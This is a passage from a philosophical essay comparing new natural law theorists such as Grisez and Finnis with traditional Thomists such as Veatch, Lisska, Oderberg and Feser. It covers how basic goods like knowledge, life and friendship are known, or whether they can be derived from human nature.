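According to Grisez and colleagues, natural dispositions toward whatever will fulfil a person's potential provide the material for understanding goods such as life and knowledge. Some of these dispositions are tendencies of a person's parts and powers toward their own activity, and others are emotional responses, including aversions. Both kinds can set people moving before they deliberate, which is how people become aware of them.

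Finnis describes the next step in his 1980 book. The child who wonders why the moon changes shape at first wants only the answer to that question. She gets it, asks another, and notices that other people have questions too. At some point she understands that finding out is good on any subject and for anyone. Finnis says this change happens so easily that people notice it only when they reflect. He thinks the child must already know some facts, including that questions can have correct answers. It also helps to know that answers tend to fit together and help explain one another. But none of these facts is about whether answers are worth having, so he denies that she infers the value of knowledge from them.

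Hittinger asked how a person moves from seeing that something is good for her to seeing that it is good for human beings generally. Grisez (1988), in *Some Critical Notes on Russell Hittinger's Book*, replied that nobody has to make this transition. A child's curiosity is her own, but she understands knowledge as a good without reference to any particular person. Grisez also insisted that the inclinations are appetites that point to the goods, as curiosity points to knowledge, and are not the goods themselves.

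To generalise that finding out is good, the child would have to start from judgments that it was good on particular occasions. So even if she simply generalised from a few pleasant occasions, as a sceptic might say, we would still have to explain how she reached those judgments.

Inclinations that point to nothing good are a harder problem. A boy who enjoys frightening his younger brother also has an urge, acts on it and gets what he wanted. Why doesn't he come to understand that dominating people is a basic good? Finnis accepts that people have urges to be cruel and to take more than their share. He says these urges need explaining in a way that curiosity does not, and that they are often a distorted pursuit of some real good. For example, some people may be cruel because having others in their power makes them feel real. This is plausible in some cases, but it means that experience alone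 doesn't separate good inclinations from bad ones. Finnis agrees, and says it does not matter how common or strong an urge is. A traditional Thomist will ask how understanding separates them, if not by knowing which tendencies fulfil a human being.

Theoretical knowledge contributes more once someone has grasped that something is good. People who know that health is good study what health is, and anyone who wants to stay well today benefits from centuries of that study. Grisez and colleagues say that scientists work from the same principle they acted on as curious children, but understand much better how knowledge contributes to a full human life.

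### Friendship and frustrated plans

People have the goods of harmony, such as friendship and inner peace, only by choosing them. But to choose friendship as a good, a person must already understand that it is one, and it is not obvious where the experience behind that understanding could come from.

Grisez and colleagues argue that the experience needed to understand a basic good comes partly from what people have willed in pursuing other goods. Suppose two children want to dam a stream. They quarrel about where the stones should go, and neither gets a dam. The quarrel frustrated what each child intended, which was to build a dam, not to get along. By thinking about what went wrong, a child can come to see harmony with other people as a good, and only then can she choose it for its own sake. The account avoids circularity because understanding a good never depends on having already willed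 that same good.

The example seems to show only that getting along is useful for building dams. The new theorists can reply that interest in knowledge may also begin with practical questions, such as where to find food, and later go beyond them. That is fair, but a spoiled plan still seems more helpful for understanding peace than friendship. Children are fond of particular people long before they have plans that a quarrel could spoil, and they probably learn more about friendship from this affection. The account allows for this, since Grisez and colleagues say only that acts of will are among the data.

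They add that people's own wrong choices can distort their understanding of these goods. Someone may come to think of religion as a way of getting God, or the gods, to go along with what he already wants. If so, some sincere reports about what religion or friendship is will be mistaken, and we can't tell which ones by counting them.

### Asking "Why are you doing that?"

Few people could list the goods they act for, so the new theorists look for them by repeatedly asking why. Suppose a friend asks a woman why she is sitting in a doctor's waiting room. She wants the doctor to look at her cough so that she can get the right medicine, and she wants the medicine so that she can get better. If the friend asks why she wants to get better, she can say that it is good to be healthy, and the friend doesn't need to ask anything else. She may have further reasons, such as a choir that is waiting for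 her to come back, but she would still have reason to get rid of the cough if she had no plans for the week.

The last answer differs in kind from the others. Grisez and colleagues call getting better a purpose, a state of affairs that will either come about or not. Health is the good that gives her a reason to care about getting better, and many other actions can serve health, such as sleeping enough or vaccinating a child. They say that if she achieves her purpose, it will "instantiate" the good.

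Suppose a violinist enters a competition. She wants to win for the prize money, which she would spend on a better violin so that she can play as well as possible. Playing well falls under excellence in work and play, a basic good on the 1987 list. Winning is only an instrumental good, and Grisez and colleagues say that people who are interested in winning are always more interested in what they hope to gain by it.

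"Always" seems too strong. Some competitors would rather win with a poor performance than lose with a fine one, and have no plans for the prize. The new theorists could say that such a person has a goal that she imagines and feels drawn to, but no reason to pursue it. They think feelings can produce quite intelligent behaviour without any reason, as when a three-year-old works out how to raid the cookie jar. But a violinist who has practised for years to win does not seem much like the three-year-old. The reply also relies on a distinction between reasons and feelings that her answers did not supply. Questioning people can show where their answers stop, but someone still has to judge whether they have stopped at a reason.

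Self-respect is a better case for the theory. An alcoholic may stop drinking to recover his self-respect and see no need to say why he wants it. Grisez and colleagues describe self-respect as satisfaction with one's own fulfilment, judged by standards one accepts. On this account, the alcoholic can recover it only by recovering the health and integrity that drinking has damaged. This goes beyond what he said, but he could probably be persuaded of it, since self-respect that returned while nothing else in his life improved would look like self-deception.

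People finish deliberating, so each chain of reasons must end somewhere. But that does not show that all chains end at the same few goods, since one person might stop at health and another at the honour of his family. To find out whether they do, someone would have to question many people in many places, or look for the answers in what they have written.

### Psychology and the possibility of anthropology

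Dialectical arguments for the list of basic goods can use evidence of this kind. Grisez and colleagues argue that psychology and the philosophical study of human beings, taken together, reveal natural tendencies to preserve life and health, to seek knowledge, to work and play well, to live on good terms with other people and with reality as a whole, and to "get oneself together". These tendencies match the goods on their list, with the last one covering both inner peace and harmony between a person's judgments and actions. They conclude that the data support the list.

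They make this claim while setting aside Freudian psychology, behaviourism and structuralist anthropology as very inadequate. They may be right about all three, but a critic will want to be sure that they did not choose the better theories partly because those theories fit the list. Psychologists also find that people seek status and take revenge, so the evidence about inclinations supports the list only for someone who already has a way to exclude status and revenge.

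Another argument starts from the fact that anthropologists can study any culture. Even among a people they have never met, they can look for how its members keep themselves alive, pass on what they know, keep the peace and approach the gods. Grisez and colleagues say that shared starting points explain why this works, and that it would be inexplicable if culture determined all human values. Finnis similarly argues in his 1980 book that an outsider who can see the point of a strange custom, even one she dislikes, has understood it as a way of pursuing something she too could pursue.

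This is a good argument against the view that cultures have nothing in common. But anthropologists could also rely on shared needs and dangers. Everyone has to eat, and everyone dies, so an outsider can expect to find farming or hunting and some way of dealing with the dead. She can also recognise a feud in a foreign country without thinking revenge is a basic good.

Grisez and colleagues also defend particular goods on the list. They reply to anyone who says that life is only a means to other goods that he must be treating the person as separate from the living body, and they think any such dualism is indefensible. But someone might believe that a permanently unconscious patient is a living body and nothing else, and still doubt that being alive benefits the patient. She would have to explain why that patient's life no longer matters, though it isn't clear that her explanation would have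 to be dualist.

### Can anyone argue that truth is not worth knowing?

Knowledge has a defense of its own. Grisez and colleagues say that anyone who argues that truth is entirely instrumental presupposes that theoretical truth is good to know, and so defeats himself. Finnis had worked out the argument in detail in an essay for a volume honouring the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, reprints it in full. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

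1. Someone who asserts a statement is committed to whatever follows from the fact that he asserts it.
2. From that fact it follows that he believes the statement and thinks it worth asserting as true.
3. It also follows that he believes truth is worth knowing.
4. If he asserts "Truth is not worth knowing", he is committed to believing that as well.
5. So he is committed to two beliefs that contradict each other.

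Brandon accepts the second step, agreeing that it is odd to say something seriously while adding that it is not worth saying. He objects to the third step because it does not specify how much truth is worth knowing. A person who asserts something shows that the truth of at least one statement matters to him. Finnis needs much more, since he sums up his conclusion by saying that, for any statement, believing it when it is true is better than believing it when it is false or disbelieving it when it is true. Brandon points out that hardly anyone has ever denied the weaker claim that some truths matter.

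Another gap in the argument, which affects the 1987 version in particular, is that a person can care whether a statement is true because of what depends on it. Suppose a man sees his sister wearing herself out over a history of medieval drainage that nobody needs, and tells her that knowledge is worth having only when it is useful. He believes this and thinks it worth saying because it is true, since a false claim would give her bad advice. But he wants her to know it so that she will get some sleep. He does not contradict himself, because this truth is useful and so worth knowing on his own view.

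Even without these gaps, the conclusion would be about the person arguing. Finnis calls statements of this kind inevitably false, because asserting them creates the facts that refute them. Brandon replies that Descartes could never coherently assert that he was not thinking, yet the statement that Descartes is not thinking is true today. Similarly, even if nobody could coherently deny that truth is worth knowing, that alone would not make truth worth knowing. A sceptic might even admit that he cannot help believing in the value of truth when he argues, but regard this belief as a habit he has not managed to break.

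So the argument shows at most that the arguer is committed to valuing knowledge, not that knowledge is good. Finnis largely concedes this in his 1980 book, where he says that the argument shows only that counterarguments fail and that the principle remains indemonstrable. He still thinks we are justified in affirming something that seems correct and that no one can coherently deny. That is reasonable within limits, and the argument is a problem for anyone who publishes articles claiming that all inquiry is pointless. But it does not support the other goods on his list, as Finnis recognises, because people can argue that play or friendship is pointless without playing or making friends.

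### What surveys of other cultures found

In chapter IV of the 1980 book, Finnis reported that philosophers who had checked the anthropological literature found, with striking agreement, that it did not support the common assumption that cultures differ too much for any value to be self-evident. His sources included surveys by Edvard Westermarck, Alexander MacBeath and Morris Ginsberg, the latest from the 1950s, and general studies by anthropologists.

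Finnis confidently concluded from them that all societies value human life and that none permits killing without some fairly definite justification. He reported that all regard having children as good except in special circumstances, and all restrict sex in some way, for example by prohibiting incest. All teach the young about theoretical as well as practical matters. All know friendship, cooperation and some form of property, all value play, and all treat their dead differently from rubbish. All show concern for powers or principles above the human. Westermarck's evidence is especially useful because he was defending ethical relativism, yet he found that the important moral differences between peoples mostly came from differences in factual knowledge, religious belief and living conditions. He made an exception for disagreements about who is owed moral duties.

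These findings count against the idea that human values vary without limit, but they fit some of Finnis's seven goods better than others. His summary does not mention aesthetic experience or practical reasonableness, although both are on his list. His example of theoretical teaching is religion, but a people may teach its children about the gods to keep the gods friendly, not because it thinks the truth is worth knowing for its own sake. The lists in the same literature also differ widely, from a single basic drive to as many as twelve, according to a 1968 review by Thomas Davitt that Finnis cites.

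*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, gives a clearer result on a narrower question. They searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. Almost all the judgments they found were favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

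This is good evidence that people widely recognise something like harmony with others as worthwhile. The study did not cover knowledge, play or beauty, so it provides little evidence about whether people everywhere value these for their own sake. It also does not show that harmony is a basic good. Curry and his colleagues explain the judgments as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, which would make the behaviour valuable for what it achieves. Finnis would say that people cooperate partly because they see that living in harmony is good in itself. It is hard to decide between these explanations using records of what societies praise, because people usually praise a generous neighbour without saying whether generosity is a means to something else.

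### Asking people what a project did for them

A researcher can also ask the people concerned. The economist Amartya Sen holds that development should expand people's valuable freedoms, or "capabilities", but this leaves open how to find out which freedoms are valuable. Alkire, in *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), used the work of Finnis and others to approach this question, and tried out a method on three Oxfam activities in Pakistan: goat-rearing, literacy classes for women, and rose cultivation.

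In this participatory method, people who took part in an activity help identify which of the resulting changes they value. Alkire compared it with an economic analysis of costs and benefits. She wanted economists to take seriously information about such things as friendship, knowledge of foreign groups, being able to buy milk and shoes, and the scent of summer roses. Several of these correspond easily to goods on Finnis's list, while milk and shoes are means to life and health. She also observed that much criticism of development concerns harm to social, cultural and religious aspects of life that poor people value deeply. A calculation based only on income would miss such harm, and any similar benefit.

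The study shows how a list of basic goods can be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the list is correct. It covers three activities in one country, and the participants had an interest in what those activities offered. If an interviewer supplies categories such as friendship and religion, people can probably find something to say under each. A better test would ask people to name the changes they valued before showing them any categories, and it would be especially informative if some answers fitted none of the categories. "What did this do for you?" and "Why did you do it?" are also different questions, since a woman might take up rose-growing for the money and come to love the scent.

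### Why consult surveys about what is self-evident?

Hittinger thought the new natural law theorists' use of anthropological evidence was inconsistent with their theory. If the goods are supposed to be self-evident to everyone, it is unclear why anyone should need anthropological surveys as a reminder of them. He took this as a sign that Grisez could not keep to his own account of how people know the first principles. This was part of his larger criticism that the theory leaves out nature.

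Grisez, in *A Critique of Russell Hittinger's Book*, answered that there are two different inquiries. One is to identify and list the basic goods, and the other is to explain how people come to know the practical principles. Both are theoretical inquiries about knowledge that people already have, and surveys can help with the list without being the source of that knowledge. Similarly, a linguist who wants to write down the rule for forming questions in English will collect examples from many speakers, but those speakers could already form questions without the linguist's help.

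The comparison works well for life and knowledge, which nearly everyone recognises in practice. Hittinger pressed the more difficult case of procreation. In a 1964 book, Grisez had argued that contraception is wrong partly because procreation is a basic good. The first consideration he offered was that having and raising children is practically universal, and he also appealed to the place of the body in human nature. Hittinger objected that this evidence determined what the principle was, and so was more than a reminder. Grisez replied that the considerations only helped to identify procreation as the object of a self-evident principle. He restated his position, saying that various theoretical arguments, including some about the organic side of human nature, show the principle to be self-evident.

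This is consistent, because a theoretical argument can show that a principle is self-evident without being the reason the principle is true. But a reader might be unable to tell whether procreation is a basic good of its own. Finnis was unsure how to classify it in 1980, and decided to treat it as part of the good of life. If surveys and arguments about the body persuade this reader, her belief depends on them, even if other people understood the good directly. Grisez's reply explains why the principle needs no proof, but it does not give her the insight. Readers like her most need an argument, since his conclusion about contraception depends on a good that they do not yet recognise as basic.

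## Deriving the goods from human nature

Traditional Thomists have an argument for readers who don't simply see that something is a basic good. It starts from what a human being is. Applied to knowledge, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings have capacities that belong to their kind, and the capacity to know things is one of them.
2. A capacity of this sort has a completion, in which it is fully developed and at work. Knowledge completes the capacity to know.
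3. Whatever completes a thing is good for it.
4. So knowledge is good for human beings.
5. Human beings are to pursue what is good for them.
6. So human beings are to pursue knowledge.

A capacity belongs to a kind if members of that kind have it because of what they are. Human beings can learn a language because they are human, but the ability to wiggle their ears is a peculiarity of some individuals.

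The argument begins with descriptions and ends with a directive, so it has to introduce an "ought" at some step. Its main defenders do this at different steps, so an objection that works against one version may not work against another.

### Where the "ought" comes in

In *Natural Law*, Henry Veatch compares living well to practising a craft. A surgeon decides how to make an incision based on the purpose of the operation, and a football coach decides which tackle to teach for similar reasons. Veatch thinks that human life also has an end, the full development of a human being, and that moral rules state what people have to do to reach it. Just as an acorn tends toward becoming an oak, human beings tend toward such things as wisdom and courage. When someone becomes wise, this is both a fact about her and the development of a potential she already had.

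For Veatch, the natural end already contains the "ought". In a passage Grant quotes, Veatch says it is "incumbent upon any human being" to try to reach this end. Pakaluk reports in *Some Observations on Natural Law* (2013) that Robert George, an ally of Finnis, called the idea that human nature has an "ought" built into it "muddled", though not flatly wrong. The comparison with surgery suggests why. The rules of surgery guide people who want to heal a patient, and a torturer with the same knowledge of anatomy will cut differently. Veatch can answer that people can't give up being human as they can give up surgery. That is true, but he still has to explain why humans must care about being fully developed.

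In *Is Ethical Naturalism Possible in Thomas Aquinas?*, Anthony Lisska describes the human essence as a set of living, sensitive and rational dispositions. A disposition is a property like the solubility of Grisez's sugar. Lisska thinks philosophers since Descartes have missed that essences are dispositional because they picture an essence as something like a mathematical class, a fixed collection of properties to which any value would have to be added from outside. If the essence consists of dispositions, he argues, then value is just the development of those dispositions. On his account, it makes no sense to ask whether the end of a natural disposition is good, because "good" means being such an end.

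Grant objects that Lisska and Veatch rely on the same ambiguity as McInerny's "knowledge is good for man". On their definition, knowledge is good because it is the end of a natural tendency, but it does not yet follow that we should pursue it. Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar criticism in a review of one of Lisska's books. In *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, Paterson takes the unusual view that Aquinas did derive moral standards from knowledge of human nature, as traditional Thomists claim, but that Finnis is right to reject such derivations.

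Grant also shows that the argument becomes valid if we add the premise that human beings ought to pursue the ends to which they are naturally inclined. We then use the philosophy of human nature to identify those ends, but the added premise is itself an "ought" that nobody has derived from facts. Some traditional writers accept this. An article in Public Discourse maintains that classical natural lawyers never derive the most basic "ought" but start with it as a major premise.

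*Is Contemporary Natural Law Theory a Beneficial Development?* (2005) quotes a derivation of this kind by the philosopher Mortimer Adler. He starts from the principle that we ought to desire what is really good for us, which he considers self-evident because nobody can think the opposite. He adds that humans have a capacity to know, which tends toward fulfilment through knowledge, and concludes that everyone ought to seek knowledge. But this conclusion follows only with the further premise that fulfilling the capacity is really good for us, which is the claim a doubter would question. Adler's principle is hard to deny mainly because it doesn't specify what is good for us.

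Once a traditional Thomist accepts a repair of this kind, the two schools agree that some practical principle is underived but still disagree about how general it is. Grisez and Finnis have a separate principle for each basic good, whereas Grant's repair requires only one, which could also help settle whether play or procreation belongs on the list. That is a real advantage, but the single principle is less evident than some of the claims it has to support. Most people are surer that knowledge is worth having than that they ought to pursue every end to which human beings are naturally inclined.

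Another option is to make the "ought" depend on something people want. In Grant's example, a boy who wants to take his girlfriend to the prom in a limousine ought to start saving his allowance, but only as long as he wants the limousine. The desire for happiness is different, because everyone has it by nature. If knowledge is part of human happiness, then everyone ought to pursue knowledge, and this conclusion rests only on factual premises. Grant thinks McInerny's solution works this way.

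The Thomist philosopher Edward Feser develops a similar argument in *Being, the Good, and the Guise of the Good* (2014). Feser holds that there is no gap between fact and value once we accept that natural things really have ends. A squirrel that can't climb or gather food is a defective squirrel, whether or not anyone minds. To get from these facts to action, he appeals to Aquinas's view that the will always aims at something the intellect presents as good. If I want what is good for me, I ought to pursue what realises my natural ends. I can't help wanting what is good for me, so I ought to pursue those ends. Feser thinks this "ought" is categorical in effect, since nobody can escape it by giving up the desire.

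This is a better argument than defining "good" as the end of a tendency, because it explains why the facts would matter to the person concerned. But I think it needs a closer link between the desire and the ends than Feser is entitled to assume.

A gambler wants what he sees as good, but it doesn't follow that he wants the completion of his nature as such. Feser can say that the gambler is mistaken about what his good is, but this assumes that his good is the completion of his nature.

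Pakaluk makes a related point with an imaginary plant that acquires reason and announces that plants don't need water. He thinks the plant would be at odds with itself as well as wrong, because its own growth aims at something that requires water. Such a plant would be odd, but a woman on hunger strike isn't confused when she refuses food, even though her body tends toward nourishment. She may be acting for another good, and her body's tendency doesn't settle whether she should eat.

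David Oderberg (2010), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, holds that reality contains norms from the beginning, and that natural goodness is as real as viscosity or radioactivity. He thinks it is a mistake to start with a list of neutral facts about human beings and then look for a way to extract morality from it. He limits natural goodness to living things. A stone has a function in the broad sense that it behaves in a characteristic way, but it can't flourish or come to harm.

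Oderberg thereby avoids Grant's logical objection, since a premise that contains a norm can support a conclusion that contains one. But he must also persuade a doubter to accept his claims that everything has a real and at least partly knowable essence, that the universe has an intrinsic order, and that this order requires a lawgiver. Lisska asks the doubter to accept less. He thinks a philosopher who never asked whether human beings depend on God could still work out natural duties from the human kind alone, and that the resulting moral theory would be incomplete but not false.

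Steven Jensen's *Knowing the Natural Law* (2015) introduces the "ought" later than the other accounts do. Charlton's (2016) review summarises the process. We observe that we have natural inclinations to various objectives, recognise these objectives as ends, think of them as good and begin to desire them, but the desire is still too weak to move us. We then consider which objective to pursue here and now by relating it to the ultimate human good, and we act when we see that a particular action will achieve that good. Thevathasan's short review of the book lists four levels: speculative knowledge, "materially practical" knowledge, "virtually practical" knowledge and action. In Charlton's example, knowing how to make mayonnaise is virtually practical until somebody uses that knowledge to make some.

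Jensen can therefore explain why a person who agrees that knowledge is good may rightly spend the afternoon asleep, which is harder on an account that moves directly from "completes" to "is to be pursued". But he needs an ultimate end to rank goods. According to Charlton's review of *Knowing the Natural Law* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Jensen identifies that end as union with God after death, and Charlton complains that this leaves philosophy for theology. Charlton also asks whether Jensen infers that something is good from the fact that we aim at it, or whether aiming at it and thinking it good are the same. If it is an inference, it needs a defense, and if they are the same, a person who aims at revenge already thinks revenge good.

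Charlton finds an ambiguity in the word "completion" too. It can mean the qualities that enable a thing to function well, or the activity for which the thing exists. A student with an excellent memory who never learns anything has the qualities without the activity. The argument about knowledge relies on the second meaning, since its conclusion is that people should find things out, not merely that they should be good at finding things out.

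### Natural does not mean frequent

All these versions take a thing's nature to be what belongs to it as a member of its kind when it develops properly, which has little to do with what happens most often. Most acorns rot or feed animals, but it is still in an acorn's nature to grow into an oak. Someone who recorded the fate of every acorn in a forest and concluded that acorns are by nature food for animals would have misunderstood what an acorn is.

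In *Life and Action* (2008), the philosopher Michael Thompson analyzes such statements, which he calls natural-historical judgments. Examples are "The wolf hunts in packs" and "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying". The mayfly statement describes a stage in the life of that kind of insect, and it is true even though most mayflies die long before they can breed. It doesn't mean that all or most mayflies breed, or that they would probably breed if nothing unusual happened, since early death is usual for a mayfly.

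These judgments follow a different logic from statistics. If 60 per cent of the birds in a wood are female and 60 per cent are under a year old, perhaps only 20 per cent are both. But the judgments "the wolf hunts in packs" and "the wolf bears live young" together imply "the wolf hunts in packs and bears live young". A natural-historical judgment also supports a judgment of defect. If the wolf hunts in packs and this wolf never joins the hunt, something is wrong with this wolf, however many others do the same.

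Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), added that lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature plays some part in the life of the kind. The peacock's bright tail matters because the peahen responds to it. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one is unusual but not defective. Foot thought moral judgments have the same structure. Human beings live by cooperating, and they can't cooperate for long unless they can rely on one another's word, so a person who doesn't care about keeping promises is defective in roughly the same way as a wolf that eats but doesn't join the hunt.

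Lisska instead separates what is essential from what merely happens to be so by considering whether it would hold in hypothetical cases. If this were an acid and that a base, they would react to form a salt and water. But if every chair in a room happens to be blue, another chair brought into the room wouldn't necessarily be blue. The test excludes coincidences, but it doesn't quite work for the acorn, because an acorn on the pavement would not become an oak. Lisska would have to add that it would do so in suitable conditions, meaning those in which an acorn develops properly. A list of what acorns do in various conditions doesn't show which outcome is proper development.

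This sense of "nature" explains how Veatch can say that merely having a desire has no moral importance. He criticises Thomas Hobbes for basing natural right on the appetites people actually have, above all the wish to stay alive. On Veatch's view, even a desire that every human being shared would not matter morally unless it fitted the end of human life.

### Three hard cases

The derivation works best for defects that most people have. Suppose the soil of a remote valley contains almost no iodine, and most of the people there have swollen thyroid glands. On the derivation, these glands are defective however common they are, because they can't properly play the thyroid's part in human life. If "natural" meant "frequent", a swollen thyroid would be natural in the valley and a normal one would be a local abnormality. The same reasoning could apply to character. If most people in some society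 had lost all interest in finding things out, this would show that they were missing something, not that knowledge isn't good for them.

The case becomes less clear if everyone has the defect. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but human beings can't, because of a genetic change in their distant ancestors. We say that human beings need fruit and vegetables, not that every human being is defective. So at some point a fault in certain animals became part of the nature of a kind, and it is hard to say when. This matters little for vitamin C, but a critic could ask why a universal tendency to favour one's own group, for example, should count as a defect and not as part of human nature.

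Revenge is a harder case because people in many societies want it, and the desire doesn't seem to be a malfunction. "Human beings avenge injuries" sounds much like "The wolf hunts in packs", and it may satisfy Foot's condition, since the fear of retaliation can protect people where there are no police. If revenge is natural in this sense, then by Grant's added premise, people should pursue it.

Traditional Thomists can answer that revenge is a distorted form of an inclination that is good in itself. In a later part of the *Summa*, Aquinas recognises a natural inclination to repel harm and describes a virtue that governs punishment. A person exercises this virtue to restrain the offender or to uphold justice, never simply to make the offender suffer. Oderberg would add that human beings are rational animals, so an urge is natural in the relevant sense only if it accords with reason. This gives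 the result most people want. It is also very close to what Finnis says about cruelty, and both explanations rely on a prior view of which version of the urge is healthy.

The last case is a capacity whose exercise does harm. Opium addiction is an easy example, because a defender of the derivation can say that the ability to become addicted is a liability rather than a capacity with its own completion, just as glass can break without having breaking as its end. Lying is a harder example, since people develop the ability as they grow up and some become very good at it. The usual reply is that lying misuses the power of speech, which exists for communication. But a skilled negotiator who bluffs is also using a power that human beings characteristically develop, and we need a reason to treat honest speech as the completion and bluffing as the misuse.

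Grant describes a doctor who is curious about the effects of certain toxins on the immune system and could test them on his patients without getting caught. The experiment would complete his capacity to know, so a theory that bases every "ought" on the agent's own happiness has to show that doing it would make him worse off. Grant thinks this would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Foot could say that the doctor is defective as a human being because human beings depend on one another, and Veatch could say that a human life includes justice as well as knowledge. Both answers require that completing the whole person take priority over completing a single capacity. That is reasonable, but it means we can't work out what to do by listing capacities one at a time.

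### Which inclinations are natural?

Deriving the goods from human nature can give the right result once someone has decided which tendencies are natural and what completes them. Critics therefore call the derivation circular. If every common human tendency is natural, then the desire for revenge is too, and the derivation would make revenge a good. If only tendencies toward a person's true completion are natural, we have to know what that completion is before we can identify them, so the derivation can't be how we find out.

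Veatch is open to the charge when he argues that human life has a natural end. He points out that Socrates achieved an excellence in being human that Hitler and Stalin did not. Nearly everyone will agree, because they already admire wisdom and integrity and condemn mass murder. The example shows that we can judge human lives, but not that we learned to do so by first studying human nature.

Finnis (1982) challenged Veatch directly in *Natural Law and the "Is"-"Ought" Question*, claiming that his own earlier work raised serious questions for anyone who read Aristotle and Aquinas as Veatch did. Grant cites this reply for the possibility that people develop their account of human nature partly from insights into what they ought to pursue. Finnis has also observed that Aristotle's main treatise on human nature is his *Ethics*, in which Aristotle tries throughout to identify the human good without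 relying on an earlier treatise about human nature.

An observer who could record everything people do, but had no idea why anything would be worth doing, would notice that some of them sit still for hours looking at marks on paper. She could find out that this changes what they later say, and that they seek out more paper. But she would apparently have to see some point in reading before she could classify it as the completion of a human capacity rather than a widespread compulsion. If Finnis is right, she can't complete her account of human nature without already having the practical understanding it was supposed to provide.

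Pakaluk's account of Aquinas suggests one solution. For Aquinas, an inclination follows from a thing's form, so we can identify the natural inclinations from the definition of a human being without first asking what is good. A human being is a substance, an animal and a rational being, and these correspond to the three levels of inclination in question 94. This reading fits the text well and makes clear that Aquinas didn't compile his list by asking what people happen to want.

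But the definition gives less guidance about the rational inclinations than about the other two. Planning revenge takes reason, as does fraud. A defender therefore has to say that reason has an end of its own, which fraud doesn't serve. This is plausible for knowledge, because someone who inquires and ends up with a false belief has failed at inquiry itself, whatever else she wanted. Knowledge may therefore be the one good for which the derivation avoids the circle, at least as far as showing that truth completes inquiry. It is much less obvious how to derive the goods of play or the enjoyment of beauty from the definition "rational animal".

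Oderberg makes the same charge against the new theorists. He says that people who consult their inclinations without any knowledge of human nature have no basis for telling true inclinations from false ones. He agrees that inclinations help us learn what is good, but he thinks they do so by giving us knowledge of our nature. He also points out that Aristotle and Aquinas constantly make general statements, such as that all men desire to know, which nobody could establish by examining only their own desires. This is a fair criticism of any view that relies on introspection alone, but it doesn't explain how a traditional Thomist excludes revenge, which the new theorists also have trouble doing.

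Oderberg thinks only metaphysics can answer whether life is still good for someone who can no longer pursue any other good. Many people believe it isn't, just as a corkscrew loses its value if there are no bottles left. Oderberg replies that life is not a tool for obtaining the other goods. Its goodness is a condition of pursuing them, so it doesn't follow that life stops being good when they are out of reach. This reply exposes a gap in the opposing argument, but it doesn't establish that life is still good for such a person. It also relies on a point of logic and hardly at all on a theory of human nature.

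The best reply to the circularity charge is probably that biologists reason in the same kind of circle all the time. A zoologist who studies an unfamiliar bird doesn't know at first which individuals are healthy or what its bill is for. She forms a view of how the bird lives, uses it to pick out the sick individuals, and revises it when the birds she judged sick turn out to be breeding successfully. Doctors similarly learned what the heart does and what a healthy heart is like together, and the result is still knowledge. Philosophers could likewise use a picture of human nature to judge particular goods, and revise the picture in light of their judgments about those goods.

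This saves the derivation from being empty, but it concedes to Finnis that the account of human nature is not independent of practical reason. The zoologist doesn't have to share the bird's view of what matters, but in the human case the evidence includes people's own understanding of why they read, play or keep their promises. Foot seems to accept a similar point, since she drew a distinction that nobody could learn from the human life cycle alone. She thought the inability to have children was a defect in a human being, but denied that choosing not to have them was one, on the ground that the human good is different from the good of plants and animals.

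Even people who accept the same account of human nature can disagree about what follows from it. The Notre Dame reviewer says that Jensen determines the purpose of sexuality largely from the physiology of the sexual organs. The reviewer prefers the view of the Dominican Columba Ryan, who objected that a person is not simply a complex of organs and that human fulfilment depends on being able to communicate with others. More generally, *Is, Ought, and Nature's Laws* in First Things accepts that the cosmic and moral orders are in harmony, but doubts that anyone can make out the terms of that harmony as precisely as natural lawyers suppose.

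### Natural ends and evolution

The derivation also requires that human capacities really have ends, and many people think biology has shown that they don't. Oderberg quotes the evolutionist George Gaylord Simpson, who wrote that man is the result of a "purposeless and natural process". On this view, eyes exist because animals that could see a little left more descendants than animals that couldn't. They weren't intended for seeing, just as human beings weren't intended for knowledge.

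Oderberg replies that purpose and design are different. We can say what condensation does in the water cycle without mentioning a designer, and people recognise what an eye is for without asking where its purpose came from. He is less convincing when he suggests that biologists call mutations random only because they have no theory of when mutations occur. Biologists usually mean that mutations don't arise because the organism would benefit from them, which could be true even if every mutation were predictable. The objection doesn't depend on randomness anyway, because natural selection is not random.

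Veatch, writing about modern science in general, offers two replies. Some philosophers of science argue that scientists still rely on something like Aristotle's causes, including ends. Others, following Karl Popper, hold that science tests hypotheses in order to predict and control nature and doesn't tell us what nature is like in itself. If so, it can't have shown that nature has no ends. Veatch admits that neither view had won general acceptance. The two are also hard to combine. Science that reveals ends would support his case, but if science tells us nothing about nature in itself, he loses the evidence of acorns and oaks and has to explain how else we know what things tend toward.

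Foot answers more simply that a natural-historical judgment describes how a kind of living thing lives during some period, not how it came to live that way. Deer escape from wolves by running, so a lame deer is defective, and Darwin's theory didn't change that. This seems right, and it is enough to answer the claim that evolution abolishes functions altogether.

A more serious objection is that a trait's function need not serve the good of the individual. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while they mate, and she often eats him. Males that she eats tend to father more of her offspring, which is presumably what the somersault is for. If so, fulfilling a natural function can be very bad for the animal. Foot can say that the male's death is part of how redbacks live, and that a male who held back would be a defective redback. But the derivation depends on the claim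 that what completes a thing is good for it, and it is hard to believe that being eaten is good for the spider.

A traditional Thomist will say that reason makes human beings different, because a rational animal can understand its ends and is not simply a means of producing descendants. This reply is plausible, but it takes its standard from reason, not biological function, so functions alone can't show which human tendencies lead to a good.

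Evolution also raises the question of whether the human kind is fixed. Lisska accepts that the goods depend on what human beings happen to have become. He says that if they had been created or had evolved differently, they would have different rights. His imaginary philosopher "Harry Stotle" thinks natural kinds are simply products of evolution, but can still work out duties for his own kind. Oderberg can't accept this much contingency, because he holds that moral truths are necessary and that an accidental order in nature could not support them.

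## Whether goods can depend on human nature without being inferred from it

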